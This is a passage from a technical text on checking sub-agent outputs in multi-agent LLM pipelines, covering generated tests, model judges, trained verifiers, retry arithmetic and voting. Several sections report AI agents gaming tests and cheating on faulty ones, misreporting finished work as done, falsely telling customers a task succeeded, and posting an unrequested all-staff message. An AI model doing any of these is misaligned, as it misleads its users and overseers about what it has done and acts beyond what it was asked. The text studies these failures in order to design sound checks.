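assert r["start"] == "2025-01-01"
assert r["end"] == "2025-12-31"
```

The next table gives tests for all seven subtasks and their results in the run that ranked Cedar last. It assumes that Cedar also published half-year revenue of $310m for July to December 2024, $334m for January to June 2025 and $356m for July to December 2025.

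| Subtask | Test | Result in the faulty run |
|---|---|---|
| R1, R2, R3 | Format: amount, currency, unit, dates and source are present and have the right types | Pass |
| R1, R2, R3 | Range: 2025 revenue is between half and twice 2024 revenue | Pass (644 ÷ 600 = 1.07) |
| R1, R2, R3 | Period: the dates run from 1 January to 31 December | Depends on the dates R3 attached |
| R1, R2, R3 | Source: the cited filing gives this amount for these dates | R3 fails |
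| R1, R2, R3 | Second route: the half-years or quarters add up to the annual amount | R3 fails (334 + 356 = 690) |
| C2, C3 | Recomputation: euros equal dollars times that year's rate | Pass |
| G | Recomputation: growth equals 2025 revenue divided by 2024 revenue, minus 1 | Pass |
| G | Consistency: all the inputs for a given year cover the same dates | Depends on the dates R3 attached |
| W | The rates match G's output and the ranking follows from them | Pass |

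The format check passes because $644m is a real amount and currency from a real filing. The period test catches the error only if the retriever copied the dates from the filing instead of repeating the requested ones. The source test is more reliable because the verifier has to find the column heading, "year ended 30 June 2025". It can still fail if the heading is ambiguous, like the "2022FY" label in the database that Kim and Huang studied. Adding up the half-years does not depend on how the annual figure is labelled, but not every company publishes half-year results.

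The tests also have to accept a partial result when the retriever returns what it found and explains what was missing. Its instructions allow this, so a test that accepts only a calendar-year amount would penalize the retriever for following them. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) handles this by defining a class of acceptable outcomes that includes qualified abstentions and referrals to someone else.

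The orchestrator must also decide what happens when an output fails a test. The delegation contracts in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) can be set to "fail closed", which rejects the output, or "fail open", which accepts it and logs the violation. The orchestrator should reject an output that covers the wrong reporting period, but probably not one that is ten words over its limit.

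### VeriMAP: tests written with the plan

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriMAP, a system that writes such tests automatically. A language model called the planner turns the user's task into a dependency graph of subtasks. For each subtask, it names the inputs and outputs, writes an instruction and adds tests. Some tests are Python assertions, which should cover the output's structure, its correctness and unusual cases. Others are plain-language instructions that tell a model what to check, such as whether a summary mentions the charges in a court case.

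A sub-agent then receives its instruction and inputs, but not the user's original task. The verifier runs all the tests and rejects the output if any test fails. The sub-agent then gets the error message or the judge's explanation and tries again, for up to three attempts in total. If the third attempt fails, the planner receives the record of the failure and writes a new plan, which starts from the beginning. The system stops after five failed plans.

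One competition problem shows what a well-chosen test can do. It asks for a value of *x* that never solves

(1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0,

whatever the value of *a*. Solving for *a* gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at *x* = 2 and *x* = −2, so both look right. But at *x* = −2 the left side is zero for every *a*, so −2 always solves the equation. A generic verifier, which had only the fraction, accepted both values. VeriMAP's plan also passed the original equation to the last step, where a Python test caught the mistake.

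In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote the plans and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini carried out the subtasks. The generic verifier, GPT-4o-mini with tools, judged each output against the subtask's instruction.

| Benchmark | Generic verifier | VeriMAP | Single GPT-4.1 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news articles) | 77.6% | 78.2% | 68.4% |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 88.96% | 93.92% | 90.24% |
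| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programming) | 28.38% | 40.54% | 36.49% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.0% | 93.6% | 91.8% |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 29.0% | 41.2% | 40.8% |

VeriMAP clearly beat the generic verifier on four of the five benchmarks. Its lead over a single strong agent was much less impressive, at two problems out of 500 on Olympiads and three tasks out of 74 on BigCodeBench-Hard. Much of the benefit depended on replanning. Without it, VeriMAP scored 32.0% on Olympiads and 31.08% on BigCodeBench-Hard.

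Two other planners gave mixed results. With OpenAI's o3, VeriMAP reached 68.4% on Olympiads, almost ten points above o3 alone. On MultiHopRAG, however, it scored lower than the generic verifier with both planners, at 55.8% against 65.8% with o3 and 64.6% against 79.0% with Claude Sonnet 4. Xu and colleagues suggest that planning may be harder than answering directly when a model already does well on a task. That could explain the result for Sonnet 4, which scored 84.4% alone, but not for o3, which scored 31.8% alone. Another possible reason is that MultiHopRAG offers little that code can test. With GPT-4.1 as planner, its tasks averaged 7.4 plain-language tests and only 0.25 Python tests, while BigCodeBench-Hard tasks averaged 14 Python tests.

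The tests accepted some wrong outputs and rejected some correct ones. On Olympiads, VeriMAP accepted a wrong answer in 55.4% of tasks, which is nearly all the tasks it got wrong. This figure overstates how weak the tests were, because the system retries rejected answers, so the wrong answers that remain are mostly ones the tests missed. On BigCodeBench-Hard, VeriMAP accepted wrong solutions in 23% of tasks, compared with 72% for the generic verifier, but it also rejected correct solutions in 22%. Requiring every test to pass makes such rejections more likely. If each of 14 tests independently rejects a correct output 2% of the time, the output fails with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁴, or about 25%.

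### Newer systems and stronger models

Newer models have superseded all of those in the VeriMAP study, and work from 2026 only partly shows how much such tests help now. *Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) also attaches input and output contracts and tests to each subtask, but chooses the repair according to the source of the failure. If a sub-agent had good inputs, it tries again. If an input was wrong, the system reruns the subtask that produced it. If the plan is at fault, the system redraws the faulty part of the graph. In the Cedar run, if the growth calculation failed its period test, the system would rerun the retrieval rather than repeat the division.

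Meta-Agent scored 82.7 on DROP, a reading benchmark, but 75.6 without verification while it built its agents. Removing planning lowered the score only half as much. But this was a single run with GPT-4o-mini. Meta-Agent scored higher on every benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Xu and Tai did not report results for that version without verification.

An Anthropic engineering post from March 2026 describes a coding system in which the coding agent and the testing agent first agree on what counts as done. They used 27 criteria for one stage of a video-game editor. With Claude Opus 4.5, the full system produced a working game where a single agent had produced a broken one, but the full system cost over 20 times as much. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer dropped the agreements for each stage and kept one evaluation at the end. Even that evaluation was unnecessary overhead for tasks the new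 model could do reliably alone. This fits the narrow gap between VeriMAP and a single GPT-4.1 agent.

### When the test repeats the misunderstanding

If the planner interprets "2025 revenue" as Cedar's fiscal 2025, it will request figures from the retriever for the year ended 30 June and write a test for the same dates. That test will accept the wrong figure, $644m, and reject the right one, $690m.

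*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) reports a similar effect in programming. The researchers collected faulty programs from five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, and had the same models write tests. Tests written in the conversation that contained the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written in a new conversation from only the task description. Asking the model to summarize the code, reason step by step or check its own tests did not close the gap. Line coverage, a standard measure of test quality, would not have revealed the gap, because nearly all the test suites ran more than 90% of the lines of code. Even the tests written in a new conversation missed about three quarters of the faults, although the researchers had deliberately chosen faults that were hard to find.

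A test with the wrong expectation can also stop someone from fixing the mistake later. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) planted faults in changes to three Python projects. For most changes, at least one generated test enforced the fault. In one case from SciPy, a test required an error message in ordinary use, so it passed on the faulty code and failed once the fault was removed.

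VeriMAP avoids part of this problem because the planner writes its tests before any output exists. But the planner bases both the tests and the instruction on the same reading of the task. A second agent could write the tests from the user's own words, without seeing the planner's instruction. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses a similar separation. One agent derives the acceptance criteria before anyone builds a game, and the expected values in the tests must come only from the specification.

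A separate reader can also notice when an instruction is ambiguous. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) gave a coding agent and an independent verifier the specifications of three small web services. Working from the specification alone, the verifier raised at least one open question in 91% of runs. For one service, they had deliberately left five points open. The verifier raised two of these in most runs, and the agent that wrote the code never raised any. A user's one-line question gives a second reader less to work with, but the reader might still ask whether the user means the calendar or fiscal year.

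### When the test covers only the easy part

In the same study, the coding agent's programs were all correct, but its tests were incomplete. Sion and April measured this by planting 46 faults in reference versions of the services. The agent's own tests caught 85.1% of the faults, and tests written by a verifier with a fresh context caught 95.4%. Tests written by GPT-5.5, a verifier from another company, caught no more than the agent's own, so the fresh context seems to have mattered more than the change of model. But the study compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at writing tests.

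Tests can miss more when tasks are longer. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for single features and hidden tests that combined them. For a database, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test did both in one query. Every model passed almost all the visible tests. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but an agent can also fail to connect two features without trying to game the tests.

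Tests of individual subtasks cannot detect some problems. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) points out that VeriMAP's tests would not detect two agents working from different versions of shared data.

The simplest remedy is to try the test on a result known to be wrong. Before using the tests for R3, the orchestrator could run them on a fiscal-year figure and see whether any rejects it. If none does, the orchestrator needs another test. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) adds cases at the boundaries of a rule and tests that check whether the output changes as it should when the input changes. For example, multiplying both of a company's revenues by ten should leave its growth unchanged, and listing the companies in another order should not change the ranking.

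### When a sub-agent works only to pass

In *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), two coding agents, running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had to rebuild a data table as a reusable software library. The 222 tests ran on a small demonstration program, since a library does nothing visible by itself. Without access to the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 of them. With access, all but one of the 12 runs passed 221 or 222. But in 7 of those 12 runs, the agent had put some or all of the tested behavior directly into the demonstration, and the corresponding part of the library was unused or missing. One agent reported that it had built the components, but it had delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library.

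Ma and colleagues exposed the unused code by disabling it. In one of these runs, they replaced the library's code for resizing columns with code that did nothing, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change broke 12 of those tests in a library that the demonstration did use. If a test checks only that a source is present, a retriever might similarly pass by attaching any filing, so the verifier should open the filing.

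Hiding the tests is a common remedy. *TDAD* withholds 30% to 60% of them while it develops an agent, and Sion and April return an example of the failure but not the test that found it. VeriMAP reveals more, sending the sub-agent the full error message, including the failed assertion. The agents in the library study saw only the names of the tests and whether they passed, not the test code, but they still tailored their work to the tests. Hidden tests therefore work better alongside an inspection of the work itself.

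The wording of the instructions also affects whether agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking a rule. Among agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, 4 of 68 broke the rule when their instructions didn't mention acceptance, and 30 of 68 did when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once agents had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents that saw one cheated too, so a pipeline should keep rejected outputs out of records that other sub-agents can read.

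Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. When shown a cheat that a test had accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Such reports are useful. Sion and April discovered that their software was running many valid tests incorrectly after a coding agent objected that the tests, not its program, were causing the failures. A contract should therefore count a well-founded objection to a test as an acceptable result and require that it be sent to whoever wrote the test.

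## Checking with other models and by repeated attempts

Many subtasks produce outputs that a program cannot test. For example, code can confirm that a quotation appears in a filing, but not whether a summary of the filing is fair. For such subtasks, a pipeline can have another model judge the output, or it can repeat the work and compare the answers. Either method is less useful the more often it is wrong.

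### Judges, judges with tools and trained verifiers

A model judge is a language model that reads the task and the output, often along with the trace, and returns a verdict or a score. It works only from the text it receives. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that the deciding evidence may be outside that text, such as in the state of a workspace or on a live web page. A judge with tools can fetch that evidence before it decides. A trained verifier is a model, usually a small one, trained on runs labeled as successes or failures. It typically returns a probability and no explanation.

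Researchers often measure these verifiers by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose a verifier gives each output a suspicion score *S*, and the pipeline flags every output above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the wrong outputs but also flags more of the right ones, and the curve plots one share against the other. For a randomly chosen wrong output *w* and a randomly chosen right output *r*, the area under the curve is

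AUROC = P(*S*(*w*) > *S*(*r*)) + ½ P(*S*(*w*) = *S*(*r*)).

It is the chance that the wrong output gets a higher score than the correct one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### How often judges miss errors

An airline's LLM agent may tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of it. Advani (2026) calls this false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* and studies it on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The benchmark uses a program to compare the final state of the database with the required one. Of 1,730 failed runs by agents from eight model families, 616 (36%) ended with a false claim of success.

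Advani tested five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) with five prompt strategies: the full trace, the trace without the agent's closing message, only the user's requests and the tool outputs, the full trace with a checklist, and the full trace with instructions to go through it turn by turn. The best of the 25 combinations, Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC of only 0.64. Giving Sonnet the benchmark's own specification of the correct result produced 0.63, so lack of information about the task was not the main problem. Confident wording seems to have been part of the problem. Three of the judges rated runs with phrases such as "successfully" as more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the actual outcome.

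Advani also reports a best AUROC of 0.54 on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments. That figure deserves less weight because it measures how well a judge separates false successes from runs in which the agent admitted failure. Both groups failed, so a judge that correctly rejected every run would have no reason to score them differently.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports a similarly poor result on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The judge, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, classified 99% of runs as failures. Most runs had failed, but the judge's confidence did not help identify the successful ones (AUROC 0.43). On this benchmark, a successful run can end with the same polite transfer to a human as a failed one.

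Newer judges do much better on web agents. The results in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) imply AUROCs of about 0.92 for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and 0.93 for a Claude Opus model. The difference from Advani's figures is probably due partly to better models and partly to the mix of failures. Advani's test contained only failures that the agent had presented as successes, while web agents also fail in obvious ways, such as repeating the same action. The judges detected such loops with an F1 score of 84% to 90%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of cases found). The language-model judges scored only 27% to 34% on unwanted side effects.

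A judge's error rates also depend on the runs it evaluates. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of three judges on web-agent runs. The judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, but a judge's error rates on one agent may not hold for another. When the analysts corrected each agent's success rate using error rates from the other agents, the results ranged from about 10 points too high to 19 points too low.

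### What the judge can see

A judge can appear to detect errors it cannot see. In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a script handled customer-support requests correctly, and a program then planted one fault in each of 300 runs, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. In 200 of these runs, the final reply did not change. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the reply still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. But it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it had detected nothing. Anyone who tests a judge should therefore also report how often it flags correct versions of the same runs.

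When Mohammadi gave the same model the full trace and told it to check each step, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of 100 correct runs. Even with the full trace, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and correct runs was only 69 percentage points, instead of 100, when the prompt asked only about the reply. The step-by-step judge caught only 18% of the runs in which the program had added an invented promise to the reply. Planted faults are also simpler than many of the mistakes agents make by themselves.

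A trace records what the agent did and saw, which may not include what has to be checked. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models as judges of 516 agent runs on tasks involving web search, files and databases, and office software. Giving the judges tools raised the F1 score of GPT-5 mini from 59.0 to 72.4 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. Most larger models without tools scored lower than both judges with tools, although Gemini 3 Pro reached 75.1. More reasoning helped less than more evidence did. With tools, GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 at medium reasoning effort and 73.8 at high effort.

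Results from newer models are mixed. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, GPT-5.5 reached 68.6% balanced accuracy from a direct prompt and 80.9% as an agent with tools, but the benefit of tools varied by model. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on successful runs and on failed ones, so guessing gives 50%. In *SkillTV-Bench* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), tools made almost no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 56.0% without them and 56.8% with them. Without tools, it accepted 91.5% of the successful runs, but only 26% of the runs it accepted had succeeded.

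It helped there to instruct the judge to plan what to check and where to look, then record its findings before deciding. An automated procedure improved the instruction's wording using cases the judge had gotten wrong, and balanced accuracy rose to 63.4%. Even a judge this weak can be useful for choosing among attempts. By picking one run out of ten, it raised the success rate from 22.9% to 45.5%.

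A program is still the better choice when it can do the checking. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a hand-written program that directly read the application's state agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a judge that could request extra screenshots agreed on 95.

### Trained verifiers

Advani also trained verifiers, some of them very simple. One type counts words and word pairs in the trace and feeds the counts to a standard classifier. On τ²-bench tasks outside its training data, it reached an AUROC of about 0.83, well above the best judge. It ran in about a millisecond, while a call to a judge took about four seconds.

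AUROC is the fairer way to compare the trained verifier (0.83) with the judge (0.64), because it does not depend on the proportion of false successes in each test set. The paper's more striking comparison is misleading. When each method flagged 10% of runs, the verifier found 72% of the false successes and the judge found 13%. But the reported precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the verifier's test set and nearly half of the judge's, so even a perfect judge could have found little more than a fifth of them by flagging 10% of its runs.

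The main weakness of such verifiers is that they learn the vocabulary of one setting. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, the best AUROC was 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new setting brought it back to 0.79–0.83. Other trained verifiers can compete with large judges. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, the best of several "decision models", which return a probability directly, reached an AUROC of 0.92 on web-agent runs, level with GPT-5.6.

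### The arithmetic of imperfect checks

If a sub-agent gets each subtask right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a chain of *n* subtasks that must all be right succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 90% accuracy per subtask, a chain of ten succeeds 35% of the time.

Now add a verifier that rejects a right output with probability *a* and accepts a wrong one with probability *b*. An attempt ends in acceptance with probability

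*A* = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*.

If every rejection leads to a fresh, independent attempt, and this continues until the verifier accepts something, the average number of attempts is 1/*A*. An accepted output is right with probability

*q* = *p*(1 − *a*)/*A*.

If a verifier catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of good outputs, then *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.2. This gives *A* = 0.855 + 0.02 = 0.875 and *q* = 0.855/0.875 = 97.7%. The chain of ten subtasks then succeeds 79% of the time, and each subtask takes about 1.14 attempts on average.

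Dividing *q* by 1 − *q* gives a simpler way to see the effect:

*q*/(1 − *q*) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*)/*b*.

The check multiplies the odds that an output is right by (1 − *a*)/*b*, which here raises them from 9 to 42.75. Accuracy therefore depends mainly on *b*, while false rejections mostly lead to extra attempts. Halving *b* would raise the chain's success rate to 89%, but eliminating every false rejection would raise it only to 80%.

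Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, measured the error rates of three verifiers against human labels on 140 runs. The last two columns below apply the formulas to ten subtasks at 90% accuracy. These columns are only illustrative, because the measured error rates are for whole runs rather than subtasks.

| Verifier and model | Wrong runs accepted | Right runs rejected | Chain of ten succeeds | Attempts per subtask |
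|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 53% | 1.37 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 82% | 1.95 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 70% | 1.60 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 84% | 2.54 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 98% | 1.63 |

With a stronger model, WebVoyager and WebJudge accepted fewer wrong runs but rejected more right ones. Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier did better with the same model. It writes its criteria from the task alone, then selects the most relevant screenshots from the run for each criterion. It accepted 1% of the wrong runs, but that is probably an underestimate of its error rate, because the team developed it on these 140 runs. On 106 other runs it accepted 8% of the wrong ones, which would give a chain success rate of 88%.

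### When retries repeat the error

The formulas assume that each attempt has an independent chance of being right. But a retriever that takes "2025 revenue" to mean fiscal 2025 will probably return $644m for Cedar every time. The next table keeps average accuracy at 90% but makes some errors permanent, so that every attempt at certain subtasks gives the same wrong output. The verifier judges each attempt independently, with the same 5% and 20% error rates as before.

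| Errors that recur on every attempt | Chain of ten succeeds | Attempts per subtask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 1.14 |
| Half | 53% | 1.29 |
| All | 35% | 1.45 |

If every error recurs on each retry, the check achieves nothing. The verifier accepts the same wrong output 20% of the time, so with unlimited retries it will eventually accept that output, after five attempts on average.

A limit on retries prevents some of this. With at most three attempts, the verifier accepts a recurring error with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The whole chain then gives a right result 35% of the time, a wrong one 24% of the time, and no result 41% of the time. The sub-agent is no more accurate, but many wrong answers have become visible failures. The orchestrator can respond to these by changing, for example, the instruction, the source or the model.

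### Where checks pay most

A check is worthwhile when the errors it prevents would cost more than the checking. Let *r* be the cost of one attempt, *c* the cost of one check and *L* the loss from an accepted error. Without a check, the expected cost of a subtask is *r* + (1 − *p*)*L*. With a check and independent retries, it is (*r* + *c*)/*A* + (1 − *q*)*L*. The check pays when

(*q* − *p*)*L* > (*r* + *c*)/*A* − *r*.

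If a check costs a fifth as much as an attempt, *L* has to exceed about 4.8*r* with the verifier from the worked example. If all the errors recur, *q* equals *p* and no value of *L* is large enough, unless a rejection leads to something other than an identical retry.

The loss tends to be large when many other subtasks depend on the output, because they all have to run again if someone finds the error later. In the revenue comparison, misreading "2025" spoils all three retrievals and everything after them, whereas an error by the writer affects only the answer. But how long the dependent subtasks take matters more than how many there are. If the retriever's figure for Cedar is wrong, rerunning the conversion, the growth calculation and the writing takes 16 seconds, much less than the 90-second retrieval. That figure is worth checking mainly because otherwise nobody may notice an error in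 it before the user acts on the answer.

Irreversible actions are worth checking even when nothing depends on them, because rerunning a subtask does not recall an email or reverse a payment. The check has to come before the action, and a model judge may not be enough. In one case from *AgentHorizon*, an agent finished a project-management task and then posted an unrequested message to an all-staff channel. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the run a success, while GPT-5.5 rejected it. Judges are poor at detecting side effects, so a software rule that blocks outgoing messages until a person approves them is safer.

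Checks are least useful on subtasks that almost never fail. If a sub-agent is correct 99.9% of the time, the verifier in the example will reject about 60 correct outputs for every wrong one it catches.

### Voting one step at a time

A pipeline can ask for an answer several times and see which one comes up most often, instead of judging a single answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a very long task, the Towers of Hanoi, using a system called MAKER. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

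MAKER gives each move to a separate model call. The call receives the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. The system discards any response that is too long (over 750 tokens) or in the wrong format, without trying to repair it. Errors occurred in roughly one in a thousand short responses, but in about one in ten responses longer than 700 tokens. Long or malformed responses also tended to come from steps on which the model made the same error repeatedly. The system keeps collecting valid responses until one answer has *k* more votes than any other.

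The chance that the right answer wins is easy to work out if every vote is either right, with probability *p*, or for one particular wrong answer. Suppose the right answer wins after *j* votes for the wrong one. It must then have *j* + *k* votes, and any particular sequence like this has probability *p*ʲ⁺ᵏ(1 − *p*)ʲ. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − *p*)ʲ⁺ᵏ*p*ʲ. The first probability divided by the second is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ, whatever the value of *j*. Every winning sequence has such a partner, so the total chances of winning and losing are in the same ratio. Since the vote is certain to end eventually, the right answer wins with probability

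1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

The system has to get every move right to solve the puzzle, so its chance of success is this number raised to the power 1,048,575. With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a million per step, and the whole run succeeds about 34% of the time. With *k* = 4, it succeeds about 99% of the time. The number of votes per step is about *k*/(2*p* − 1), so raising *k* from 3 to 4 adds only about one vote per step. The required *k* grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

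Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and *k* = 3. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the formula predicts success 99.9% of the time, and the run had no errors.

Few real tasks are this convenient. The researchers knew all the steps in advance and put the strategy in every prompt, because they wanted to test execution separately from planning. Each call needed only the current position. The researchers also knew the right answer to every step, so they could measure *p* beforehand and choose *k* to match. The answers were so short that a program could compare them exactly. Two research summaries, by contrast, will hardly ever match word for word, so a model has to decide whether they agree, and its mistakes affect the vote.

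The steps were also nearly equal in difficulty, though one needed 18 rounds of voting. A single step on which the model usually gives the same wrong answer would ruin the run, and extra votes would make that answer more likely to win. If the model is right with probability *p* = 0.4, the right answer wins 23% of the time for *k* = 3 and 16% for *k* = 4. The Cedar retriever could easily repeat the same wrong answer in this way.

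### When models make the same mistakes

Using different models may not avoid repeated errors, because different models often make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. This agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. A judge model that makes the same error as the model it is grading marks that error as correct, so judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially related ones.

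Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of judges loses from this. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Many of these questions divide human readers too, so the figures may overstate the problem for subtasks with a clear answer.

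Legal questions produced a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not always select the right answer.

For two verifiers that both have to accept an output, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that a wrong output gets past both. If they accept wrong outputs with probabilities *b*₁ and *b*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance is

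*b*₁*b*₂ + ρ√(*b*₁(1 − *b*₁)*b*₂(1 − *b*₂)).

In tests on 15 open-weight models, using one method of reading their judgments, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The results below come from applying these values to both the false acceptances and the false rejections of two copies of the verifier from the worked example.

| Verifiers | Wrong outputs accepted | Chain of ten succeeds |
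|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 79% |
| Two, same family (ρ = 0.36) | 9.8% | 89% |
| Two, different families (ρ = 0.26) | 8.2% | 91% |
| Two, independent errors | 4% | 95% |

The second verifier helps a good deal, but choosing it from another family adds only two points. Gorbett and colleagues' measurements also suggest a small benefit. Two verifiers from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for two from different families. With a different way of reading the models' judgments, the rates were 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. Each verifier's accuracy mattered more than its family.

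Switching to a newer generation of models from the same company can change a judge's answers more than switching to a different model family. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tested how well models find the mistake in agent runs. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer on 52 of 57 runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.5 agreed on only 16. A second set had ten successful runs mixed in. Both GPT-6 judges reported a mistake in all ten, while GPT-5.5 and o3 each did so in three. GPT-5.5 and o3 agreed on only 21 of the 57 runs in the first set, so at least one of them was wrong on most of the others, which shows that disagreement between judges is not a sign of accuracy.

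Checking with a different kind of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language-model judges and decision models make correlated errors, and that using one after the other brings only small gains. Sampling the same judge repeatedly helps even less. Mohammadi found no measurable gain from a majority vote over three samples.

Judges can also check an answer in different ways. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) describes a system for mathematics problems in which one judge solves the problem without seeing how the first agent reached its answer, and another looks for the first faulty step in the solution. The judge that solves the problem independently at least cannot be misled by a persuasive but faulty argument.

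Checking models for contradictions can expose some of the errors they share, even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite separately, for example "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. When they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this test caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted, depending on the dataset. It misses errors that a model makes consistently, so it would not catch two judges that both mistake Cedar's fiscal year for the calendar year.

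Some of the largest gains have come from new evidence. Tools added about 13 points for both models in *AJ-Bench*, and a verifier in *OpenComputer* came much closer to human verdicts when it read an application's state directly. In Advani's data, false success made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail settings but only 3% in the telecom setting, where the simulated customer could check the result. The settings differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. For Cedar, a second model that reads the same annual table may well repeat the error, but checking the half-year reports would expose it.

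## Putting the results back together

Even a perfect verifier can check only the output it receives. Some requirements apply to several outputs together, so the orchestrator has to check those itself during recomposition, when it combines the outputs into the final result.

### How good parts make a bad whole

Suppose a couple asks for a four-night trip that costs at most €1,600. The orchestrator assigns flights, hotel, meals and excursions to four sub-agents. Each returns a preferred option and a cheaper one, with these invented prices:

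| Subtask | Preferred option | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | €560, lands at 15:10 | €440, lands at 22:40 |
| Hotel | €640, reception always open | €520, reception closes at 22:00 |
| Meals | €360 | €280 |
| Excursions | €180 | €120 |
| Total | €1,740 | €1,360 |

Each preferred option is reasonable, but together they are €140 over budget. No sub-agent could see what the others were spending. Switching one option to its cheaper version saves at most €120, so the orchestrator has to switch at least two. Of the 16 possible combinations, 11 fit the budget.

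Four of those 11 pair the late flight with the hotel whose reception closes at 22:00, so the couple would arrive too late to check in. The flight sub-agent assumed they could check in at any hour, and the hotel sub-agent assumed they would arrive earlier. Cedar's fiscal-year figure caused the same kind of problem.

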